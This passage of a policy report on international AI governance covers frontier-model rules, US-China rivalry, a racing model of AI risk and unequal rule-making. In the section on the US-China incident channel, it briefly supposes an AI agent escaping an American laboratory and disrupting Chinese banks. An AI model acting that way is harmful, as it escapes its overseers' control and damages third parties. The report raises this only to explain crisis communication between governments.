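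Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, object that the panel's first report does not explain how its independence is secured or demonstrated. The rules on nationality and disclosure help, but a member who discloses a tie to an AI company can still keep it.

The panel experts' terms run until February 2029, but only one more session of the Dialogue is certain, on 3–4 May 2027 in New York. Its new chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on priorities for AI governance before a UN review that September. The General Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) and the founding resolution.

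### One model under three sets of rules

A large developer in San Francisco that is about to release a frontier model in the United States and Europe must obey SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It may also have signed the EU's code of practice under the AI Act and joined the voluntary federal scheme that President Trump created in June.

| | European Union | California | US federal government |
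|---|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by presumption | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Officials decide in a classified process |
| Before release | Developer tests the model, normally with outside evaluators, and reports to the AI Office | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments | Developer may give agencies up to 30 days' access |
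| Thieves copy the model's weights; nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report | No duty under the scheme |
| Developer loses control of the model and someone dies | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are still in danger | No duty under the scheme |

Most of the duplication takes little extra work. The developer can assess the model's risks once and write up the results twice, confidentially for the AI Office and publicly for California. The federal agencies can examine the model during the same month. Tanner and colleagues point out that Trump's order does not mention testing, so it is unclear whether this access will duplicate the tests that the government's AI centre runs under separate agreements.

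A developer can also manage the differences. When one rule is stricter than another, it can satisfy both by following the stricter one, for example by reporting every death within the shorter deadline. Small companies have a harder time. Faveri and colleagues found firms unsure which rules and standards to follow and which auditors to hire.

The mismatch causes more trouble for governments than for this developer. After the theft in the table, European officials would know that somebody had stolen a powerful model, while the Californian agency might hear nothing. Anyone who later compared the two sets of incident reports could conclude that the model was safer in California. New York and California have worked together on a shared definition of an AI incident, which would solve this problem between the two states.

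No duty in the table forbids what another requires, so none of them conflict outright. The serious conflicts would be over who may have access to a model. If the US government again ordered a developer to cut off foreign access, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, and the AI Office demanded access to evaluate the same model, the developer could not obey both. Secrecy could cause a milder conflict, because the AI Office may want every relevant test result, including some that American officials have classified.

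### Would one organisation do better?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether a single international organisation should govern AI. They found that centralisation would save effort and give the organisation more political weight, and could discourage forum shopping. But a central body might be slow and brittle, and the stricter its rules, the fewer countries would join. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, while being locked into a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching in the meantime whether the scattered institutions began to organise themselves.

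The UN Dialogue supports the worry that wider participation leads to weaker rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all members will accept. Merging the other forums into it would probably have produced a weaker code of conduct than the G7's.

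In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas argues for living with many institutions. He thinks overlapping bodies can experiment and learn from one another, and accepts that small, like-minded groups may have to settle some norms first. Chesterman, reviewing the book, finds this optimistic. He objects that it relies on a "we" who will make good choices, when the governments and companies with power over AI have different incentives and no common plan. He also thinks major international institutions usually follow a crisis, and recalls that when UN members discussed AI in 2024, they had little interest in an ambitious new body and even less money for one.

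Chesterman's objection counts against both plural and centralised governance, because governments that will not coordinate twenty forums are unlikely to give real power to one. Defenders of plural governance can at least point to its resilience, since the British and Singaporean institutes carried on when the American testing centre stopped publishing its assessments in 2026.

The claim about experiments is weaker, since governments learn from an experiment only if somebody compares the results. UN India's *AI explained* reports that the UN panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and found that people rarely test whether the frameworks work. The panel is due to publish a brief on the effectiveness of different governance tools, which, if it is good, will help plural governance more than another summit would.

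### Accepting each other's checks

Mutual recognition means that governments accept each other's checks instead of repeating them. It goes further than a crosswalk such as Singapore's, which does not excuse a company from either framework. SB 53 contains a one-sided version, under which California may let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

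At a United Nations meeting, one speaker asked for "minimum practical compatibility" in areas such as testing and incident reporting, so that countries could recognise one another's safeguards and still introduce rules at their own pace. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes that the UN Dialogue work to make national rules compatible and develop a shared framework for evaluating frontier models. A shared framework would require far less negotiation. If the ten members of the international testing network recognised each other in pairs, they would need 45 agreements, while under one common standard each member would need to qualify only once.

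Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results, so they may all repeat the first tester's mistake. Suppose a government's test misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time. If a second government runs an independent test with the same miss rate, both will miss the capability only 9% of the time. Without the second test, the chance of missing it stays at 30%. A developer might also take its model to the most lenient tester in the group.

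Aviation authorities around the world had relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second fatal crash, in March 2019, China and then the EU grounded it before the United States did. The European regulator then reviewed Boeing's repairs itself. Trusting the Americans had saved foreign authorities work, but they had kept enough expertise and legal power to stop relying on them.

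For AI, governments could safely recognise each other's paperwork, such as descriptions of a model or a company's safety procedures. They should be slower to give up separate tests for the worst dangers, at least while the tests are as unreliable as they appeared in the network's joint exercises. A second test is useful only if it differs from the first, because two institutes that run the same questions through the same software will tend to miss the same problems.

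### Telling harmful fragmentation from harmless

Counting forums will not settle the argument over fragmentation, because it is unclear what would exist without them. If the G7 had never written its code of conduct for AI, there might have been a global code or none at all.

Researchers could get better evidence by describing the same twenty accidents to regulators in several countries and asking which ones the developer would have to report, and how quickly. Differences in legal wording would matter little if the answers matched. But if half the accidents had to be reported in one country and not in another, nobody could tell from the official figures whether AI was becoming more dangerous.

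Company behaviour would also help show whether fragmentation is doing harm or good. It is doing harm if developers move risky work to the place with the weakest rules, or if safety staff spend so much time on paperwork that they run fewer tests. It may be doing good if a rule that works in one place is soon adopted elsewhere, as happened when European and Californian law incorporated the safety frameworks from Seoul.

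The most worrying discovery would be that one government could not pass on a warning another needed because they belonged to different groups. But barriers can also arise between members of the same forum. In 2026 the White House interrupted the British institute's access to new American models for 17 days, even though both countries belonged to the same testing network.

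## Rivalry: the competing leadership of the United States and China

The most important barrier for frontier AI is between the United States and China. Each government says it wants to lead other countries towards safe and useful AI. Whether that worsens their rivalry depends on the kind of leadership each offers and how each reacts to the other.

### Leading a joint effort or leading a bloc

A state leads a joint effort when it seeks a rule that its main rival could accept on the same terms, and it leads a bloc when it gathers followers partly to gain an advantage over that rival. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen if the rival joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone worked better with each new member, whereas CoCom, the committee through which Western governments limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, would have had no purpose if the Soviet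 Union had been a member.

A bloc can still make good safety rules for its own members. But if it excludes one of the two countries where companies build frontier models, much of the danger remains outside the rules.

### Two plans in one week

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Three days later, China presented its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

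| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to other countries | Packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications | Open-source technology, infrastructure and training |
| What followers must do | Join "America's AI alliance" and align their export controls | No condition on export controls |
| International bodies | Promote American values, resist burdensome rules and counter Chinese influence | Work through the UN, including its scientific panel and Dialogue |
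| Frontier risks | Names specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the agencies that should test for them | Calls in general terms for risk assessment and emergency response |

On the day the American plan came out, President Trump signed an order creating a programme to export these packages. Groups of companies propose a "full stack", meaning everything a country needs to run AI. Federal agencies can support the proposals they choose with loans, guarantees and other finance.

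The American plan also recommends penalizing allies that sell rivals the technology Washington is withholding. The penalties include tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. A country that refuses to align its controls could therefore end up worse off than if Washington had never asked, which makes this part of the plan coercion rather than leadership by the test used earlier.

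China's plan reads much more like an invitation to a joint effort, but openness was also easier for China to promise because it had little leverage to gain by withholding technology. In 2025, advanced chips were the scarcest ingredient of frontier AI, and the best ones were American designs.

*The AI Action Plans*, an analysis on the law and national security website Just Security, finds that the two governments' policies are more alike than their language. Both want to spread AI quickly through their own economies, help companies export it, and manage risks without holding back development. They approached this position from opposite directions, as the Trump administration gave safety a lower priority than its predecessor had and China slowly began to say more about frontier risks. Both governments also support open-source models as a way to win users abroad.

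This convergence doesn't necessarily make cooperation easier, because two governments that want the same foreign customers have more to fight over than two that want different things. Just Security also judges that neither wants strong safety measures that its competitors might ignore, which is the same problem the ten states faced in the earlier example. The similarity helps most where both governments fear the same outcome, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because neither gains if the other suffers an attack.

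This finding is compatible with the widening divide between the United States and China that Tanner and colleagues saw in the 2026 summits. They looked mainly at who joined which forum, and governments can pursue similar policies in separate forums.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, but not the United States.

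The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its members commit to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. This fits awkwardly with China's insistence that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing anyway and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023.

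WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Neither Xinhua report describes a power to inspect developers, set binding standards or punish a member, or gives the number of countries that must ratify the agreement before it takes full effect. At the end of 2026, WAICO has a signed agreement, a headquarters and members, but it is safest not to assume that it can compel anyone to act until there is evidence that it can.

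The clearest benefit announced at the launch was Xi's promise that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. If every place went to the other 28 founding members, each would get about 36 a year. That would help a ministry short of specialists, but it is small compared with the data centres and chips a country needs to run its own AI industry.

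WAICO has features of both a joint effort and a bloc. Its aims would still make sense if the United States joined, and Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. But China chose the host city, wrote the original proposal and is the only member named above with developers near the frontier. The United States has little reason to send officials to Shanghai to discuss rules that China helped to draft, much as China had little reason to adopt a code written by the G7.

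### Why defence can look like attack

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe and prompt them to take similar steps. The first state then sees their response as proof that it was right to worry. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending.

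Jervis's first point was whether defensive capabilities can be told apart from offensive ones, and with AI this is difficult. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. A data centre that trains medical models can also train military ones. Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in the long run, but governments that expect attackers to benefit first have a reason to develop it quickly.

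Chip controls can set off the same spiral. American officials restrict chips because they fear what the Chinese military could do with them. Chinese officials see the restrictions as an attempt to keep their country poor and weak, so they spend more on their own chips and tighten their control of minerals that American industry needs. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes how each side saw the other as the problem before their leaders met in Washington that September.

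The idea applies only if both sides mainly want to be safe. Many supporters of American controls think China's government would instead use superior AI to dominate its neighbours, so reassuring it would only help it catch up. Chinese hawks make the equivalent argument about the United States. Because the disagreement is about intentions, more evidence about chips or models rarely settles it.

### A race in which hostility reduces care

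In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They showed that hostility can make teams take more risks even when every team dreads an accident. The model has five variables:

- *Number of teams*, n.
- *Capability*, a number between 0 and μ for each team. A larger μ means that skill matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.
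- *Care*, s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- *Enmity*, e, from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e.
- *Information*, meaning whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

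In the version where everybody's capability is known, suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes complete care, the follower can win by setting its level of care just below 0.8. That victory would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, because it would have nearly an 80% chance of being safe. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5, so the follower cuts corners.

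The leader anticipates this and reduces its own care to 0.4. A victory by the leader is now worth 0.2 to the follower (0.4 × 0.5). To win, the follower would have to reduce its own care below 0.2, which would make its victory worth less than 0.2. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting care further, so the leader wins and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In this version, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The results below use the same lead of 0.2.

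| Enmity | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

The leader's own skill is the same in every row. It takes less care only because the follower becomes more willing to gamble.

The two main strategies for dealing with China are to widen the lead and to reduce the enmity. In the formula, either one makes the leader more careful, but a policy that does one at the expense of the other can make the leader less careful. For example, if export controls increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's care falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 63%.

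Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take complete care. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 42%, because each team can see how much care it would have to give up to win. This is a reason for diplomats to be careful about exchanging details of how capable their countries' best AI systems are. It doesn't apply to exchanging ways to make those systems safer, because the model of the race leaves out the possibility that teams can improve safety without slowing down.

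### What the model gets wrong about states

In the model, the race ends when one team wins. But if an American company built a vastly better AI, China would still have nuclear weapons, a huge economy and its own AI developers. A state can usually bear coming second, so it should be less willing to take risks than a team in the model. However, leaders who believe the first country to succeed will stay ahead forever may behave like the teams in the model, whether or not they are right.

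Teams in the model choose only once how much care to take, and they cannot make deals. Governments meet repeatedly, observe some of each other's behaviour and can offer concessions. Their enmity also changes, partly because of the policies they use to win.

The biggest difference is that companies, not governments, choose how carefully to train a model, and the three American developers with the strongest public models compete fiercely with one another. Suppose OpenAI is ahead of its nearest American rival by 0.05, with an enmity of 0.25, and ahead of its nearest Chinese rival by 0.4, with an enmity of 1. The American rival would undercut OpenAI if its care exceeded 0.2, while the Chinese rival would do so only if it exceeded 0.4. OpenAI would therefore still choose 0.2 if new chip controls increased its lead over the Chinese rival to 0.6.

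These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a national lead gives companies time to be careful only if something stops them from racing each other, such as a law that applies to all of them, which the United States does not have at the federal level. The common claim that a lead gives companies this time omits that condition.

### New controls on both sides

Two sets of export controls in the autumn of 2026 show how far the rivalry had gone. China published its draft on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but could still serve foreign customers through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. China's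 commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American rule followed a month later. Chinese developers had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced new limits on this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

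The rule could slow China considerably. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. But American leverage may shrink as China learns to do without American chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but had ordered few. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

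China's draft is weaker evidence of hostility than the American rule. It still lets foreign customers use Chinese models, and a government worried about misuse would have good reason to control the export of dangerous ones. China may also have wanted to protect its technology. In 2025 it promoted openness as an alternative to American restrictions, then drafted its own restrictions once it had technology worth withholding.

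Export controls can also lead to cooperation. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined several other countries in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits sales of nuclear technology. They were still enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Washington and Beijing would have a joint rule if both restricted exports of AI models that could help terrorists build biological weapons and agreed on how to identify such models. Their current controls mostly cover different technologies and are partly directed at each other.

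### What the two governments put in writing

Trump and Xi met three times in the seven months to November 2026. Stan (2026) recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Officials held the first round of a new AI dialogue in September, shortly before Xi came to Washington, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The Biden administration had held one round of talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not become regular.

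The September summit produced the firmest results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments had also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", or SI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

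China's account of the same talks was more modest. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). But both governments announced the incident channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the channel is the best-documented result of the year's talks.

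The channel could prevent a war nobody wanted. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and started to disrupt Chinese banks, Chinese officials might assume the American armed forces had sent it. A call within the hour, with technical details to help Chinese engineers stop the agent, could persuade them otherwise.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. The channel also depends on both sides answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

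The November meeting in Shenzhen added less in writing. In the Chinese embassy's account, Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (News Made Clear, 2026) notes that the account sets out no specific new rules. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

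### What officials said

Two claims about the Shenzhen meeting went much further than the written accounts. One was that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report on a financial news aggregator, quotes him telling NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

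News Made Clear summarises a Reuters report of similar remarks, but places them in a Fox News interview on the same day. In that version, Trump said both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. He may have given two interviews. Either way, the Reuters report supports the broader claim that Trump described a shared interest in safety rules, but the exact phrase comes from a weaker source. Nobody has produced a text of the guardrails.

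The other claim, which Bessent made on CNBC on 20 November, is that the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He said the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

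This understanding has a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. Bessent's version covers much more, but it is only one official's description. The word "involved" could describe a general who studies a plan for a day or an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice.

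Even so, the military understanding might hold better than its vagueness suggests. Each government has its own reasons to keep a person in charge, because neither president wants software to start a war or make him unnecessary. The understanding will come under pressure in a crisis if one side believes the other has handed its decisions to faster machines.

Officials' remarks are also unreliable forecasts. On the morning of the September talks, Trump expected no moves towards guardrails and said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He claimed that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within three days, his government announced the dialogue and the incident channel. He may have been reassuring American companies, or may not have considered a dialogue a guardrail.

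His administration has been more consistent about the limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi stressed human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But their positions also overlap. In September, both had rebuffed calls from people in the American technology industry to slow AI down, according to an Al Jazeera report republished as *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

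### Do bids for leadership deepen the rivalry?

The rivalry started before most of the bids for leadership described here. The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chip sales to China in October 2022, more than a year before the first AI summit and almost three years before the two action plans. The November 2026 rule closed a gap in those controls, which Washington would probably have wanted to close even without any interest in international leadership.

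There is better evidence that the rivalry shapes how each country leads. Just Security links China's image as a champion of multilateralism to its opposition to American export controls. It also suggests that Beijing probably promoted WAICO more energetically because "America First" had left a void. The White House plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

The United States and China have kept talking while they compete. Between May and November 2026, China founded WAICO and drafted its export controls, while the United States expanded Pax Silica and tightened its chip rules. In the same months, their talks advanced from discussions with no signed result to an incident channel and a reported understanding on military AI. None of these competitive steps interrupted the talks, which suggests that new bids for leadership do not quickly damage cooperation. Before the September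 summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two countries might cooperate on the most dangerous risks, and so far he has been roughly right.

That record covers only seven months, and nobody can say how far the talks would have gone without the new controls. It suggests leadership bids mostly reflect the rivalry. Such bids are most likely to deepen the rivalry when a leader makes other countries choose sides, as the American plan does by linking technology to export controls. A country that accepts has to restrict its trade with China, which gives Beijing a direct grievance against the alliance. An American proposal for common testing methods would not have this effect.

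### The case for getting ahead first

Supporters of an American lead have a serious safety argument. If the United States is far enough ahead, its developers can stop to fix a dangerous AI system without losing the race, whereas any pause looks reckless when China is only weeks behind. In the model of the race, a team with a large enough lead can take every precaution even when the teams hate each other.

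They also doubt that China would keep a promise that outsiders could not check. American developers face scrutiny from courts, journalists, opposition politicians and employees who can complain in public, while Chinese developers face much less. On this view, the country with the more open system should set the first rules, and others can join after seeing them work. Bessent put the argument more bluntly, telling CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

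The argument depends on what the US government does with the lead. It has sought early access to developers' models, which could help it find dangers, but it hasn't required companies to slow down when they find one. The lead also has to last long enough to be useful. The best downloadable models follow the frontier within months, so a year-long pause would use up the whole lead.

China's government can likewise argue that rules written in Washington serve American companies and that only a strong China can guarantee fair ones. If both governments conclude that they must win before they can safely cooperate, both will race.

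### The case for a bargain

People who favour a joint bargain point first to the weakest-link problem, since neither country can make the other's developers careful by setting a good example. They also doubt that China would accept rules that a victorious United States had written without it, except under pressure that would tempt China to cheat.

Cold War history gives them some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had largely caught up and neither side expected to win. But the two countries had already banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when the Americans were still well ahead. Rough equality may help rivals reach a bargain, but it isn't essential.

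The obvious weakness of such a bargain is verification, which may be even harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A government that honoured a secret bargain on AI could fall behind one that cheated. Supporters therefore need to start with promises that are worth keeping even if the other side might break them, such as warning each other about escaped agents, or promises that inspectors can check, for example by counting the chips in a data centre.

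The United States could use its lead in chips to bargain for inspections. It could offer China more or better chips if China let inspectors see where they went and how much computing power each site used. The exchange would give Washington information it now lacks and Chinese developers hardware they want. The offer would lose value each year if Chinese chips improved, and the few orders for the H200 suggest that Beijing may already prefer to wait.

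Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text that defined an AI incident and named the officials who must report it would be a modest result, but it would commit both governments to the same duty, which no text they have signed at an AI summit has done.

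## Unequal rules: who is left out when leaders write them

If Trump and Xi agreed on a text about AI incidents, the other 191 members of the UN would have had no part in writing it. Many of those governments want common AI rules too. They worry that whoever writes the first version will settle the details in their own favour, and that those details will last.

### Why the first rule tends to stay

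In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner published a study of how states had shared out radio frequencies and satellite positions. Other scholars of cooperation had concentrated on cheating. Krasner pointed out that states may all want a common rule, and have no wish to break it, yet disagree over which rule. The result then depends on power, including the power to decide who takes part and who moves first.

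Suppose a leader and a follower need a common rule for testing AI models. Rule A is worth 3 to the leader and 2 to the follower, while rule B is worth 2 to the leader and 3 to the follower. Without an agreement, both get 0. If the leader adopts A first, the follower does best to adopt it too, because it gets 2 instead of 0. If the follower had adopted B first, the leader would have gone along for the same reason.

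Now suppose that a few years later the leader offers to move to B. The follower would gain 1 from the new rule, but it would lose 2 by retraining its inspectors and rewriting its laws, which now fit A. It therefore declines, and A stays in place even though the follower never preferred it.

The follower is still better off than it would be with no rule, so the leader has not coerced it. But the follower had its best chance to bargain before anyone adopted A, when the leader also stood to lose if talks failed.

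Rich countries launched the first satellites and took the positions they wanted above the equator. Poorer countries spent years demanding a share, and in 1988 the International Telecommunication Union, where they had a majority of the votes, guaranteed every country at least one position. The guarantee also forced hardly anyone to move, because it applied mainly to frequencies that few satellites were using yet.

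### Three different complaints

A government may complain that it had no part in writing the rules, that they favor the leading country's companies, or that the leading country is using safety to keep others from getting the technology. Governments often make these complaints in the same speech, but they need different remedies.

A government left out of negotiations may object to its exclusion even if it accepts the rule itself. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI needed rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". An invitation would meet this complaint, although a small delegation may still have little influence.

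Rules can favour the leading state's companies even when every government helps write them. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, a company that earns $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while one that earns $50 million would spend 20%. The difference may be unintended, but large companies have more chances to shape the rules. Tanner and colleagues describe how the AI executives whom France had invited to Évian discussed regulation with the G7 leaders over a working lunch. Officials had good reason to consult people who understand the models, but a start-up in Dhaka had no comparable access to them.

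This complaint is weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary AI products, because the European and Californian thresholds for the most advanced models exempt almost every developer in poorer countries. The complaint would become stronger if governments adopted President Macron's November proposal to make companies accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. That might bring in Google and Meta, which refused to sign in Paris, but it would also make newcomers accept terms that their established competitors had already found comfortable enough to sign.

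Gatekeeping means using safety rules or access conditions to keep others from gaining a technology. It can be hard to recognise because a restriction may have a sincere safety purpose and still protect the leader's advantage. Two useful checks are whether the restriction also applies at home and whether outsiders can gain access by meeting a published standard. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the American public went without it too. In June, the US Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models for foreigners only, and even Britain could not get an exemption. Whatever danger the department had in mind, its order looks much more like gatekeeping than Anthropic's decision does.

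### Who belongs to what

The best-known figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by a UN expert advisory body. The report covers seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

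The figure of seven is partly a result of what was on the list. One item was a statement by G7 ministers that no other country could join, so only G7 members could have joined every item. The figure of 118, or 61% of the UN's members, is better evidence of exclusion.

Participation has widened since then. In February 2026, 86 countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). In July, 163 governments sent delegations to the UN's Global Dialogue. Texts focused on frontier models have fewer backers. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, twice the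 number of governments on the Dutch list of 10 November.

UN secretary-general Guterres has said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That cannot be literally true. It would mean that only 52 of the 163 delegations came from countries that had taken part in one before. But at most 30 UN members stayed away from Geneva, so at least 56 of the 86 countries that signed in New Delhi must have been there. Guterres may have been relying on an older list of initiatives like the advisory body's, but he was probably right that the Dialogue reached many governments that earlier forums had missed.

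### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: an unequal bargain that lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a prominent example of a lasting rule that treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested a nuclear device before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their weapons for the time being. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections. American and Soviet diplomats wrote most of the text.

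In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The other governments had pressed for both promises.

The nuclear powers kept in part their first promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many members use it in medicine, farming and power generation. But many developing countries thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export limits broke the bargain. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty. India could then buy civilian reactors and fuel while keeping its nuclear weapons, though most of the treaty's members had agreed not to have any.

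The record on disarmament is worse. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to around 12,000, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. None of the five has disarmed, and China is building more.

Yet about 190 states belong to the NPT. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most members had no serious plan to build a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. In return, their neighbours promised not to build one either, which was worth having even though five more distant powers were exempt. Many also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and that ally usually wanted them to sign. In the example's terms, rule A gave them 2, and they could see no way to get 3.

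The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave the states without nuclear weapons one good chance to ask for more. The members made the treaty permanent in exchange for further promises, including a ban on nuclear tests. Diplomats finished the test ban the next year, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Without another expiry date, the states without nuclear weapons have had much less to bargain with. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them joined.

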